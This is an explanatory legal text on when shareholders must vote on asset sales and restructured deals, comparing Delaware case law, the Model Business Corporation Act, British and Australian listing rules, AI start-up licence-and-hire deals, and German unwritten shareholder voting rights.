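Quillen asked whether the assets were "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation", and whether the sale was out of the ordinary and substantially affected the company's existence and purpose. He answered no to both questions. Signal had been buying and selling whole businesses for twenty years, so another sale did not change what kind of company it was.

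He also explained why gradual change deserves different treatment. Shareholders have elections in which to object when a company turns into a conglomerate over many years, but not when a company with a single business sells everything in one transaction.

Gimbel lost his argument that the sale needed a shareholder vote, but he did better with his other complaint, that the board had recklessly accepted too low a price. The directors had approved the deal in a meeting that lasted a couple of hours, without an updated valuation of the oil reserves. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc* (1974), the Chancellor agreed to halt the sale if Gimbel put up $25 million as security. So a board that doesn't need a shareholder vote can still have to defend the price in court.

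Seven years later, *Katz v. Bregman* reached the opposite result. Chancellor Marvel required a shareholder vote before Plant Industries could sell its Canadian subsidiary, which had only 51% of the company's assets. The subsidiary was also the company's only source of profit, according to LexPlug's *Katz v. Bregman*, a summary for law students. Plant had historically made steel drums, and after the sale it would have made plastic ones.

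The loss of all the profitable operations is a better reason for the result than the move from steel drums to plastic drums, which does not obviously strike at the heart of a company.

*Hollinger* concerned Hollinger International, which owned the *Telegraph* in London, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and other papers. In 2004 it agreed to sell the Telegraph Group for $1.2 billion. The highest bid for the Chicago papers had been $950 million. If those two groups had been the company's only assets, the Telegraph Group would have made up 56–57% of their combined value.

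Strine did not require a vote. The Chicago papers were profitable and had good prospects, so the company would still have a real business. The *Telegraph*'s prestige mattered only as far as buyers would pay for it, because he read section 271 as protecting investors' capital, not their pride in owning a famous newspaper. Investors also could not have expected the company to keep any particular title. In 2000 it sold most of its Canadian papers, which belonged to a group that brought in over half its revenue, and nobody demanded a vote.

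One shareholder would also have decided any vote. Hollinger Inc., which Conrad Black controlled, owned 18% of the equity but had 68% of the votes.

The law firm Faegre Drinker's guide *Is a Stockholder Vote Necessary?* (2022) covers two more cases. A June 2026 update still relies on these older decisions.

| Case | Share of assets sold | What was left | Vote needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gimbel* (1974) | 26% | Trucks, aerospace and other businesses, with about 85% of revenue | No |
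| *Katz* (1981) | 51% | Plastic drums, without the only profitable operation | Yes |
| *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) | 80% | A company that existed to hold and sell securities and give the profits to charity | No |
| *Thorpe v. Cerbco* (1995) | 68% | A company without its main profitable segment | Yes |
| *Hollinger* (2004) | 56–57% | Profitable Chicago newspapers and some smaller titles | No |

No percentage separates the sales that required a shareholder vote from those that did not. Shareholders had a vote at 51% and 68%, but not at 56% or 80%. The business left after the sale is a much better predictor of the results. Strine also noticed that where courts had required a vote, there was great doubt about whether the rest of the business could survive, usually because it was not profitable. *Oberly* is a little different, since that company's business was selling securities.

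Strine left open whether selling a business held through subsidiaries counts as a sale of the parent's assets. Hollinger International held the Telegraph through a chain of subsidiaries, and it argued that it was therefore not selling any assets of its own. Strine disliked this argument because most public companies hold their businesses this way, so shareholders would hardly ever get a vote. Section 271 was amended in 2005, the year after the decision, and now counts the assets of wholly owned subsidiaries as the parent's own. *An "Easily Side-Stepped" and "Largely Hortatory" Gesture?* (Clagg, 2009) is about this amendment.

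### Rules with a number in them

The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that the American Bar Association maintains and many states have adopted, handles the same problem with a calculation. Section 12.02 requires a shareholder vote if a sale would leave the company without a significant continuing business activity. Under a safe harbour, a company automatically counts as keeping a significant business if what remains accounted for at least 25% of its total assets and at least 25% of either its revenue or its pre-tax income in the last financial year.

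A company that keeps 30% of its assets and 30% of its revenue is within the safe harbour and needs no vote. A company that keeps 20% is outside it and may or may not need a vote, so a court has to apply the general standard.

The New York Stock Exchange rule on issuing 20% or more in new shares, which Open Casebook describes, also covers some smaller issues that would give somebody control of the company. Section 251(f) uses the same percentage, and both rules protect shareholders from dilution. Neither covers a company's sale of a division for cash.

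Until July 2024, Britain had a much broader rule for companies with a premium listing, the stricter of its two main categories. Shareholders voted on any purchase or sale outside ordinary trading that reached 25% of the company on any one of several measures, including assets, profits and price relative to market value. If the bakery chain had held such a listing, its shareholders would have voted on the $80 million purchase that Delaware leaves to the board.

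The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British listings, replaced that vote with a duty to disclose the deal. It kept shareholder approval for reverse takeovers, in which a company buys something so large that it effectively becomes a different company. The regulator wanted to attract more listings to London. It also accepted that the vote added cost and delay, and that a seller might prefer a rival bidder who did not need a vote.

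These points are reasonable but mainly about competition between markets and between bidders. They don't show that the vote failed to stop bad deals, and some economists had found that it did deter them. The new rule is only a little over two years old, and a bad acquisition can take longer than that to show up in the accounts.

Australia's exchange may instead require more shareholder votes. Its rules generally require a vote before a listed company issues more than 15% in new shares within a year, with exceptions for some takeovers. In 2025 the exchange let James Hardie, a building-materials company, exceed that limit without a vote in order to buy AZEK, an American decking maker. Investors protested, and the exchange began consulting on whether shareholders should vote on such deals.

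### One sale under several rules

Suppose the bakery chain has two divisions, its shops and a wholesale business that supplies bread to supermarkets. The board agrees to sell the wholesale division for cash. The division has 55% of the chain's assets, 45% of its revenue and 60% of its profit. The shops keep 45% of the assets, 55% of the revenue and 40% of the profit.

In Delaware, the share of assets being sold does not settle the question, because it falls between the shares in *Katz* and *Hollinger*. The remaining business looks healthy, since the shops make money and bring in most of the revenue, and the company still sells bread. These facts are much closer to *Hollinger*, so the board probably does not need a shareholder vote.

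A shareholder who wanted a vote would still have some arguments. The Telegraph Group produced less than half of Hollinger International's earnings, while the wholesale division produces 60% of the chain's. If the chain had started as a wholesaler and opened its shops only recently, the shareholder could also argue that the chain was abandoning its historic business, as in *Katz*. A careful lawyer would not promise the board a win.

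Under the Model Act, the lawyer can promise that the sale needs no shareholder vote. The shops have more than 25% of both the assets and the revenue, so the safe harbour applies. It does not matter which division came first.

The former British rule gives the opposite answer with the same certainty, because 55% of the assets is well over its 25% limit.

| Rule | Calculation | Vote needed? |
|---|---|---|
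| Delaware, section 271 | 55% of assets sold, but a profitable business remains | Probably not |
| Model Act, section 12.02 | 45% of assets and 55% of revenue remain; each needs 25% | No |
| Former British listing rule | 55% of assets sold; the limit was 25% | Yes |
| British listing rule since July 2024 | Disclosure replaces the vote | No |
| New York Stock Exchange | No new shares | No |

The Model Act and the old British rule both use the figure of 25%, but the British rule required a shareholder vote once a company sold a quarter of itself, while the Model Act requires none as long as the company keeps a quarter. The British test was whether the deal was important. The Model Act's test is whether the company still has a business, which also decides most of the Delaware cases.

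### Bright lines and standards

Lawyers call a rule like the Model Act's 25% a bright line, and a test like Quillen's a standard. Strine saw merit in both. Bright lines let people who plan deals know where they stand, and they limit litigation. He also acknowledged that Delaware's courts had preferred to do justice in each case, and that their decisions gave less certainty than one would like.

*Gimbel* shows how that uncertainty can put both sides at risk. The plaintiff sued on 24 December, and the court heard the case on 4 January and decided it on 10 January, five days before the sale was due to close. Burmah could withdraw if litigation delayed the deal, which Signal expected to bring in some $36 million in saved interest and extra earnings during 1974. But if the sale went ahead and the court later found it unlawful, undoing it would have been extremely difficult. Quillen concluded that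 whichever side lost might suffer harm that no later judgment could repair.

A fixed threshold would not have avoided all of this, because Gimbel's complaint about the price would still have gone to court. It might also have produced a worse result. The sale covered 26% of Signal's assets, so the old British threshold would have required a vote, even though Signal kept businesses with about 85% of its revenue.

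A numerical threshold also requires a choice of what to measure. Signal's oil business was 15% of the company by revenue, 26% by assets and 41% by net worth. Quillen discussed an earlier case, *Philadelphia National Bank v. B.S.F. Co.*, in which a company sold shares that made up 47.4% of its consolidated assets on the books. The court used the shares' actual value and put the figure at 75% or more. That case arose under a loan agreement, not section 271, but a fixed percentage under section 271 would raise the same difficulty. Book values are easy to check but sometimes badly wrong. Market values are a better measure, though people go to court over them.

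The Model Act's combination seems the best of these designs. Most sales leave a company with far more than a quarter of its business, and for those the board can settle the question by arithmetic. Courts then have to judge only the sales that leave less than that. The 80% sale in *Oberly* would fall outside the safe harbour, so a judge could still consider that the company existed to sell securities.

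The right threshold for requiring a shareholder vote depends on which mistake is worse. A needless vote delays the sale by some weeks and may lose the buyer, whereas skipping a necessary vote may mean losing the business for good. That favours a low threshold, but shareholders who have to vote on every middling sale will probably stop reading the papers. German courts, which created a voting requirement without a statute, set the threshold much higher, at roughly 80% of the assets. Any threshold gives a manager who wants to avoid a vote a reason to sell slightly less than the limit or to split one sale into two.

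## Deals restructured to avoid a shareholder vote

A size threshold that triggers a shareholder vote on asset sales has no effect if managers arrange the deal as something else. Under company statutes, voting requirements and appraisal rights depend on a deal's legal form, and the people who plan the deal usually choose that form.

### One takeover in several forms

Suppose a larger rival offers to buy the bakery chain with its own shares. It will issue 900,000 new shares worth $50 each, so the holder of each of the chain's million shares will receive nine-tenths of a rival share, worth $45. The rival already has three million shares outstanding. Neither company is listed, and the rival's charter allows it to issue the new shares.

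In a merger, the rival absorbs the chain, and the chain's assets, contracts and debts pass to it automatically. The chain's shareholders vote, and so do the rival's, because the new shares equal 30% of the existing ones, above the 20% exemption. Open Casebook notes that buyers more often merge the target into a wholly owned subsidiary. The buyer is then the subsidiary's only shareholder, and the buyer's board casts the vote, so the rival's own shareholders would not vote.

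In a share purchase, the rival makes an offer to each of the chain's shareholders. Nobody votes, because the chain itself is not selling anything. The rival gains control once it owns more than half the shares, but anyone who refuses to sell remains a shareholder until a later merger.

In an asset sale, the chain transfers everything it owns to the rival for the 900,000 shares, and the rival agrees to take over the chain's debts. The chain then dissolves and hands the rival's shares to its own shareholders, who can approve the sale and the dissolution at the same meeting. Lawyers must list and transfer each asset, and some contracts can't be transferred without the other party's consent. But the outcome for the shareholders is the same as in the merger, since they hold shares in the rival and the chain no longer exists.

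| Form under Delaware law | Do the chain's shareholders vote? | Do the rival's shareholders vote? | Do the chain's dissenters get appraisal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger with the rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merger with the rival's subsidiary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Purchase of shares | No, each decides whether to sell | No | Only in a later merger |
| Asset sale, then dissolution | Yes, on both steps | No | No, unless the charter grants it |

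Appraisal, the right to be paid in cash for one's shares at a price set by a court, can matter more than the vote. Suppose the holders of 200,000 of the chain's shares object to the price, and a court would value their shares at $50 each. After a merger, the rival owes them $10 million in cash, although it meant to pay only in its own shares. After an asset sale, they receive rival shares worth $9 million, on the same terms as the chain's other shareholders. The chain's shareholders vote in both cases, so changing the deal from a merger to an asset sale removes only their appraisal right.

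Control can also change hands when a company issues new shares. Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* describes a 2026 case about MPower, whose two large lenders owned about 25% of its stock. The lenders exchanged roughly $109 million of debt for shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the previous financing round, which raised their stake to about 85%. Holders of more than half the stock demanded a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one.

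### Farris v. Glen Alden

Under the de facto merger doctrine, a deal that has the effect of a merger carries the same protections as a merger, whatever its form. The best-known example is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's decision in *Farris v. Glen Alden Corp.* (1958).

Glen Alden was a Pennsylvania coal company with falling revenue and about $14 million in tax losses that it could set against future profits. List Industries, a Delaware holding company with interests in cinemas, textiles and property, bought 38.5% of Glen Alden's shares in 1957 and placed three directors on its board. In March 1958 the two companies signed a "reorganization agreement" under which Glen Alden would buy nearly all of List's assets, pay with 3.6 million new shares, and take over List's debts, including a $5 million loan that List had taken out to buy its Glen Alden shares. List would then dissolve, and Glen Alden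 would be renamed List Alden.

Glen Alden was an odd choice of buyer, since List's shareholders would end up with 76.5% of the combined company and List's directors with eleven of the seventeen board seats. But making Glen Alden the buyer had a legal advantage. Pennsylvania had amended its statute in 1957 so that shareholders of a company that bought assets had no appraisal right. List's shareholders had none either, because Delaware did not give one for asset sales. Glen Alden told its shareholders in the proxy statement, sent before the vote, that nobody would have appraisal rights.

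Holders of a majority of the shares, not counting List's, approved the plan. Farris, a shareholder, sued on the day of the meeting. He argued that the deal was really a merger and that the company should have told shareholders about their right to be paid fair value.

The court agreed. It traced the appraisal right to an 1858 railway case, in which a shareholder who objected to a consolidation could treat his old company as dissolved and take the value of his shares. The right was meant to keep people from being forced out of one company and into another. The court therefore asked whether this deal would do that to Farris. He would go from a coal company to a conglomerate about twice the size, with seven times the long-term debt. The book value of his shares would fall from $38 to $21, while List's shareholders would see theirs rise from $7.50 to $21 for each new share they received.

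The book values are weaker evidence than they look, because shares in a declining coal company may be worth much less than book value. But that is a good reason to have a court value the shares.

The 1957 amendments were a harder obstacle. The bar association committee that drafted them had written that the amendments would overrule earlier cases granting appraisal in such deals. The court replied that nothing showed the legislature intended this, and that the text covered only a purchase of assets "without more". Here the seller also dissolved, its managers took over the buyer, and its shareholders received a majority of the buyer's shares. The court added that even if this was a sale, List, the nominal seller, was really the buyer, and Pennsylvania gave appraisal to the shareholders of a company that sold its assets in this way.

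The shareholders' approval was invalid because they had not been told of their rights, so the deal could not go ahead. Glen Alden's lawyers had conceded that paying dissenters in cash would have made the deal impossible anyway.

The rule shareholders had won did not last long. In 1959 the Pennsylvania legislature amended the statute again, this time declaring that it was abolishing the doctrine of de facto merger.

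The de facto merger doctrine survives mainly to protect creditors when a company sells its assets and leaves its debts behind. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Fizzano Brothers Concrete Products, Inc* (2012) concerned an unpaid judgment against a software company whose business another company had acquired. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *Corporate Successor Liability Expanded Under De Facto Merger Doctrine* (2012), the court kept the general rule that a creditor with a contract claim must show some continuity of ownership between the two companies.

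### Hariton v. Arco

The Delaware Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Hariton v. Arco Electronics, Inc* (1963). Arco agreed to sell all its assets to Loral, another electronics company, for 283,000 Loral shares, and then to dissolve and distribute those shares. About 80% of Arco's shares voted, all in favour. Hariton, who had not voted, sued to stop the deal. He first claimed that it was both unfair and illegal, but he dropped the unfairness claim.

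The court accepted that the sale had the same result as a merger but upheld it. It reasoned that the sections on mergers and asset sales were "of equal dignity", so planners could use either. Under this doctrine, called independent legal significance, a deal valid under one section of the statute need not satisfy another section that would give the same result.

In two earlier cases, Delaware courts had held that a company could not use a charter amendment to cancel dividends it already owed to preferred shareholders, but could cancel them through a merger. These rulings were a precedent for Arco's deal because they let a company use one part of the statute to get a result that another part did not allow.

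Hariton had also conceded that Arco could lawfully have sold its assets and then dissolved in a separate step. The court thought this concession showed that his case was weak. If the law banned only combining the two steps, companies would have to guess how long to wait between them, and shareholders would sue over whether they had waited long enough.

*Hariton* is still good law in Delaware, as Open Casebook's page on the case notes.

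Each court's choice looks more natural given the facts of its case. *Farris* involved an insider with a large stake, a reversed sale and a possible transfer of value to that insider's shareholders. In *Hariton*, no shareholder voted against the deal, and the plaintiff had stopped arguing that the price was unfair. Neither case shows how well its rule would work on facts like the other's.

The concession about separate steps also applies to splitting a sale. If the bakery chain sells ten shops a year for four years, each sale may be too small to need a vote, although the chain ends up with no shops. Past sales can even make it easier to sell more without a vote, as they did for the sellers in *Gimbel* and *Hollinger*. A rule that adds together sales within, say, two years would cover a sale split over a short period, but it would also cover companies that regularly sell assets for good reasons.

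### Preferred shareholders' vetoes

A company's charter often gives preferred shareholders a veto over changes to their rights. The scope of that veto depends heavily on how lawyers word it, as two Delaware cases show.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989) arose from Time's takeover of Warner. A Chris-Craft subsidiary owned all 15.2 million shares of a series of Warner preferred stock. Warner needed the consent of two-thirds of those shares to "amend, alter or repeal" any charter provision in a way that harmed the series. In the planned merger, Time would replace the shares with its own preferred stock. For the purposes of the case, everyone accepted that this would leave Chris-Craft worse off.

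Chancellor Allen held that Chris-Craft had no veto because the harm came from the conversion of its shares, which the merger section of the statute allowed. Warner would also have to amend its charter to remove the old preferred shares, but he regarded that as housekeeping after the merger that harmed nobody.

Chris-Craft also relied on a clause that required consent to "alter or change" the preferred shares' rights. Allen noticed that its wording closely followed section 242 of the Delaware Code, which covers charter amendments and not mergers. Its drafters presumably knew this. They had also written a separate veto over mergers that would give the preferred shareholders stock ranking behind other stock in the new company. That veto did not apply because Time was offering its highest-ranking stock. Allen admitted that his reading gave the "alter or change" clause little effect, but he thought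 any reading would make some clause redundant.

Nine years later, a few more words led the Delaware Supreme Court to the opposite result in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998). Avatex was in poor financial condition, and its preferred shareholders alleged that all of its remaining value belonged to them. The company set up a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into Xetava, which would then take the Avatex name. The preferred shares would be converted into ordinary shares, giving the preferred shareholders about 73% of the new company and the ordinary shareholders 27%. If the allegation was right, the merger would move more than a quarter of the company's value from the preferred shareholders to the ordinary shareholders.

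The Avatex charter required a two-thirds vote of one series of preferred shares for any harmful amendment, alteration or repeal of its provisions, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Avatex argued that the requirement applied only if the company survived the merger with an amended charter. Because it would not survive, it argued, the merger would not amend its charter.

Chief Justice Veasey rejected Avatex's reading because it would make the word "consolidation" meaningless. In a consolidation, both companies disappear into a new one, so no charter survives to be amended. The drafters must have meant to cover deals in which the charter disappears, and its disappearance was a repeal. The preferred shareholders therefore had a vote.

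Veasey did not ask whether Xetava had any real business purpose, and he did not overrule *Chris-Craft*. He also told future drafters that a veto over amendments alone does not cover mergers. Adding the Avatex phrase extends the veto to mergers that remove the preferred shareholders' protections and harm those shareholders. Investors who want a vote on every merger can ask for terms that say so explicitly.

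Not all investors followed this advice. Business Law Today describes a later suit by Benchmark, a venture capital firm whose preferred shares in Juniper carried vetoes over harmful changes to their rights and over new issues of stock. Juniper used a merger to turn the preferred shares into junior shares with weaker rights. The Court of Chancery refused in 2002 to stop the merger because the vetoes did not mention mergers. The *Avatex* opinion was already four years old, so even experienced investors like Benchmark can leave gaps in their vetoes.

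Courts may also treat a right to consent as weaker than a right to vote. In *Matulich v. Aegis*, a shareholder challenged a parent company's use of the 90% rule to merge with its subsidiary. He argued that the court should count certain preferred shares, whose holders had to consent to a merger, and that the parent would then fall short of 90%. *Delaware's High Court Distinguishes Between Statutory Right to Vote on Merger* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2008) explains that the court did not count those shares because a contractual right to consent is different from a statutory right to vote.

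### Licence-and-hire deals

Since 2024, several large technology companies have obtained the staff and technology of AI start-ups without buying the start-ups. The large company hires the founders and many of the engineers, and pays the start-up for a licence to use its technology. The amounts below come from press reports.

| Start-up | Buyer and date | What moved | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
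| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman, another founder and most of the staff; a licence to its models | $650 million |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | Both founders and some researchers; a licence to its models | $2.7 billion |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | The chief executive and some engineers; a licence to its coding technology | $2.4 billion |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | The founder and other staff; a licence to its chip technology | $20 billion |

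All four start-ups were private, so they did not have to publish a proxy statement or the result of any vote. Outsiders know little for certain about who approved the deals or how the money was divided. Inflection's investors reportedly got back somewhat more than they had put in. The Windsurf employees whom Google did not hire were left in a company without its leaders. A few days later, another AI company, Cognition, bought the business and promised all of these employees a share of the proceeds.

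The board of such a company has a good argument that section 271 does not require a shareholder vote. The licences were reportedly non-exclusive, so each start-up still owned its technology and could license it to others. Employees are not assets a company can sell, and they can leave. A shareholder could cite *Katz* in response, because the court there looked at what remained after the sale. An AI company without its researchers may not have much of a business left, even if it still owns its technology.

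Avoiding a vote was probably not the main purpose, though, because a few founders and funds typically hold most of a start-up's shares and can approve a merger in writing within days. A buyer may instead hope that a licence will attract less scrutiny from competition authorities, whose reviews can take many months.

The form of the deal also affects who gets paid. Venture capital funds usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back first if someone buys the company. Suppose investors put $100 million into a start-up, and a buyer pays $150 million. In a merger, the investors take the first $100 million. If the buyer instead pays the $150 million as a licence fee, the money belongs to the company, and the board decides whether to distribute or spend it. The buyer can also pay part of the price directly to the engineers as salaries and signing bonuses, and the investors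 receive none of that money.

Standard venture capital terms treat an exclusive licence of substantially all the assets as a sale of the company. They don't cover a non-exclusive licence, much as "amend, alter or repeal" didn't cover the Warner merger. EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, reports that more charters now close this gap by naming a "Material IP License or Personnel Transfer" as an event that triggers payment to investors. If a company licenses its core technology to a larger one and its chief executive and main engineers move there too, such a charter treats the licence and the moves together as a sale.

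EquityZen has an interest in reassuring people who buy such shares, and the industry's standard documents offer little support for its account. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American trade body, publishes templates that most start-up financings use as a starting point. Its summary of the latest revision, in *Model Legal Documents*, covers investments paid in stages and new national security rules, but not licence-and-hire deals. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* doesn't mention such deals either. Investors who want the new clause probably still have to negotiate it themselves.

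A well-drafted clause can redirect the licence fee or give investors a veto over the licence, but it can't make the engineers stay. Investors who block the deal may end up owning a company whose staff have left anyway.

### Form or substance

The argument for judging a deal by its form, as for bright-line rules, is certainty. Under *Hariton*, a lawyer can read section 271, count the votes and tell the board that the sale is valid, while under *Farris* the lawyer has to predict how a judge will see the deal as a whole. Glen Alden's lawyers lost in *Farris* even though they had relied on an amendment that its drafters said would allow this kind of deal.

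The argument for judging a deal by its substance is that a protection does very little if the person it restrains can avoid it by choosing a different form. Appraisal exists for shareholders who think the majority has accepted a bad deal. If the board can remove that right by structuring a merger as a sale, shareholders will tend to lose it in the deals where they are most likely to use it.

Which argument is stronger depends largely on who can fix the wording. Preferred investors negotiate their vetoes with lawyers before they invest. If a court enforces the words strictly, the next investor can ask for better ones, as the court in *Avatex* invited investors to do. Strict reading also protects the other shareholders from a veto that nobody agreed to. It can be expensive for an investor, as the Juniper case shows, but Benchmark could at least have asked for different words.

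The argument for looking at a deal's substance is much stronger for ordinary shareholders, who are in a weaker position. Only the board can propose a charter amendment giving them appraisal in asset sales, so the directors, who benefit from this gap, can keep it open. The legislature can change the law, as it did in 2005 when it counted subsidiaries' assets as the parent's own, but that does not help shareholders whose deal has already closed.

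The *Avatex* phrase, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", suggests a way to get some of both. The parties write a rule about effects in advance, so a court can look at the result of a deal without inventing a protection. Limits on an AI agent could be written the same way. This works best when the effect is easy to recognise, such as the loss of a particular right. A veto over anything that "substantially changes the business" would bring back most of the uncertainty of *Farris*.

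Delaware directors also owe fiduciary duties in every transaction, which provides a check whatever form the deal takes. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Young Women's Christian Association of Rochester and Monroe County v. Hatteras Funds* (2026) concerned an investment fund whose directors had accepted the same duties as company directors. According to the complaint, the directors sold the fund's entire portfolio, worth about $305 million, for units in a troubled start-up, supposedly as the first step in dissolving the fund. They approved the sale immediately, without outside advice, and then never pursued the dissolution. The buyer had also promised to help finance the fund manager's next funds. The fund has since lost 98% of its assets.

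Vice Chancellor Laster let the claims against the outside directors and the buyer proceed. An extract in Syfert's *Warner Commun. v. Chris-craft Indus*, a citation index, shows that he also saw no conflict between independent legal significance and recognising that the sale resembled a merger. A deal can be valid in form while the directors who approved it are liable for doing so. But the Hatteras investors had to sue after the money was gone, whereas a vote or an appraisal right would have given them a way to act before the sale closed.

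## Fundamental decisions that no list mentions

The *Avatex* phrase extends a veto that investors already have, but it doesn't cover a harmful decision that the people who wrote the list never thought of. German courts have worked on this problem since 1982, when they began to require shareholder votes that no statute mentions.

### The German list

A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the company, and the supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders act through the general meeting, and the Stock Corporation Act lists its powers. According to Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025), these include appointing members of the supervisory board, deciding how to use the profits, amending the articles, changing the company's capital and dissolving it. Structural changes such as mergers need the approval of three-quarters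 of the share capital represented at the meeting.

The list is in principle complete, as Schulz and Pikulska (2025) explain in *Holzmüller Doctrine in International Corporations (Part I)*. The management board decides everything else and does not take orders from shareholders. Section 119(2) lets the board choose whether to ask the general meeting to decide a management question. The board may want to ask because the shareholders' approval reduces the managers' liability if things go wrong.

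The list includes asset sales. Under section 179a, a contract to transfer all of a company's assets does not bind the company without a three-quarters vote. The company still needs the vote if it keeps only a few insignificant assets, but not if it keeps a viable business. Delaware's "substantially all" test can cover sales of a smaller share, since 51% of the assets was enough in *Katz*.

### Holzmüller

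A Hamburg company traded in timber and ran a seaport business that had outgrown the timber trade. In July 1972 its shareholders amended the articles so that the company could hand over its business, "wholly or partly", to other companies. A member of the management board told them the purpose was to move the port into a new subsidiary. That November, without a shareholder vote on the transfer, the company set up the subsidiary and transferred the entire port business to it in exchange for nearly all the subsidiary's shares.

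The port brought in about 80% of the company's sales, according to Schulz and Pikulska. In the judgment, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, the court gives no percentage but describes the port as by far the more valuable part of the business in both assets and earnings.

A shareholder with about 8% of the capital sued in June 1975. His company still owned all of the subsidiary that now held the port, but he had lost his say over the port because the parent's management board cast the votes in the subsidiary. Lawyers call this loss of influence the mediatisation effect. Rödl & Partner's *Unwritten general meeting responsibilities of German stock corporations in the M&A context* (2024) gives the example of dividends, since the parent's shareholders no longer take part in deciding what happens to the profits of the transferred business.

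New shares in a subsidiary are the greater danger. Shareholders in German companies normally have a pre-emption right, which lets them buy new shares in proportion to their holdings before outsiders can. In a subsidiary that right belongs to the parent, so the parent's managers can give it up. Suppose the bakery chain moves shops worth $54 million into a subsidiary with a million shares. The subsidiary then sells another million shares to an outsider for $27 each, half their value. The subsidiary is now worth $81 million, and the chain's half is worth $40.5 million. The chain's shareholders have lost $13.5 million without a vote or a chance to buy the cheap shares.

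The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for company law, refused to declare the transfer void. The rule on whole-asset transfers, then in section 361, did not apply because the company had kept the timber business, which was still profitable in 1972. The court also refused to extend the rule to transfers of a company's most valuable part. A contract covered by the rule is ineffective without a shareholder vote, so nobody could deal safely with a management board whose power to sign depended on such a vague test.

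The court relied on section 119(2) instead. It reasoned that some decisions are formally within the managers' powers but affect the shareholders' rights and property so seriously that managers cannot reasonably believe they may decide alone. In those cases, the option to ask the general meeting becomes a duty. Moving the port was such a decision because it concerned the core of the business and fundamentally changed the company's structure. The 1972 amendment did not help the managers because it permitted transfers in general but did not approve this one.

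But the duty was purely internal. Under section 82, only a statute can limit the management board's power to bind the company towards outsiders, so the transfer remained valid. In principle, a shareholder could still demand that the company take the business back. But this shareholder had waited two and a half years, while the port prospered and adapted to its new structure, and the court thought that was far too long.

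He did win protection for the future, because the court held that the subsidiary could not issue new shares unless the parent's shareholders approved by the majority they would need for an issue by the parent itself. The court refused to extend this rule to every subsidiary decision that needs a three-quarters majority, because some, such as a change of name, hardly affect the parent's shareholders. Section 251(g) of the Delaware Code contains a similar safeguard for companies that put a holding company above themselves, but the legislature wrote that one in advance.

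### Gelatine

After *Holzmüller*, managers had to work out which other decisions were fundamental enough to need shareholder approval. Böffel (2016) describes the legal scholarship on this question as almost impenetrable, with every conceivable combination of size thresholds and qualitative tests. The court did not clarify the question until April 2004, in two rulings about the same gelatine producer.

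The producer owned a British and a Swedish company and moved its shares in both into a new subsidiary. The Swedish company supplied 30% of the producer's revenue and the British one made no difference to its finances, according to Quimbee's *Gelatine*, a case summary for students. The general meeting approved the move afterwards. Some shareholders challenged the approval, arguing that it needed three-quarters of the capital and had not received it.

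The court held that this move had not needed a vote. Shareholders' unwritten right to vote applies only in exceptional cases, when a restructuring affects their core power to decide on the company's constitution and has consequences close to those of a charter amendment. The transaction must also be roughly as large, relative to the company, as the one in *Holzmüller*. Lawyers usually take this to mean about 80% of the business, though they disagree on whether to measure assets, revenue or profit. Approval then requires three-quarters of the capital represented.

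The court also stopped basing the vote on section 119(2) and openly accepted that it was developing the law beyond the statute. Some scholars prefer an analogy to section 179a and similar provisions, which Fest (2022) sets out in the lecture slides *Einheit 14*. Under that analogy, a missing vote would have invalidated the contract, as it does under section 179a. The court wanted to give shareholders a say without putting the other party at risk, so it kept the rule that a missing vote does not undo a deal with outsiders.

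FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), a later edition of the same course, reports broad agreement that unwritten voting rights exist but still presents three competing justifications for them.

### Spin-offs, sales and acquisitions

Since 1995, German companies have been able to use the Transformation Act to spin off a business, transferring all its assets and contracts in one step. This generally requires a three-quarters shareholder vote, even for a small division. A management board can avoid this vote by transferring the assets one by one, in which case only the unwritten rule could still require shareholder approval.

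| How a German company parts with a business | Do shareholders vote? | If the managers skip the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of all its assets | Yes | The contract does not bind the company |
| Spin-off under the Transformation Act | Generally yes, whatever the size | The spin-off does not take effect |
| Piecemeal transfer to its own subsidiary | Only at about 80% of the business | The transfer is valid |
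| Sale of one division to an outsider | Generally no | |

In 2006, the Federal Court of Justice explained the difference between the last two rows, which look the wrong way round because the company keeps the business in one case and loses it in the other. After a sale, the parent owns the proceeds and no longer owns the business, so no management board stands between the shareholders and that business. This reasoning follows from the mediatisation theory, but it is less convincing as protection for investors, who might well prefer an indirect stake in a good port to cash that the managers will reinvest.

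The largest unsettled question is whether shareholders must approve acquisitions. Commerzbank agreed in 2008 to buy its rival Dresdner Bank without asking its shareholders. A Frankfurt court held the next year that it should have asked them, but the appeal court disagreed. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice considered the narrower issue of whether shareholders could overturn a resolution approving the managers' conduct. They could do so only if the managers had clearly and seriously breached their duty. The legal uncertainty protected the managers, because a breach could hardly be clear when the law was unclear.

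Bayer's purchase of Monsanto for about $63 billion in 2018 also went ahead without a vote by Bayer's shareholders. At the next annual meeting, shareholders refused by a majority of votes to endorse the managers' conduct. The vote embarrassed the managers but had no direct legal effect.

The newest ruling on subsidiaries concerns Biofrontera, a German drug company whose American subsidiary produced about 80% of the group's sales. In December 2020 the parent's management board gave the subsidiary authority to issue new shares. The board filed the change in a register but did not announce it. The following July it disclosed plans to list the subsidiary on an exchange. The largest shareholder demanded a general meeting, which the board refused to call, and the subsidiary issued the new shares that autumn. Further share issues eventually cut the parent's stake to 4.5%.

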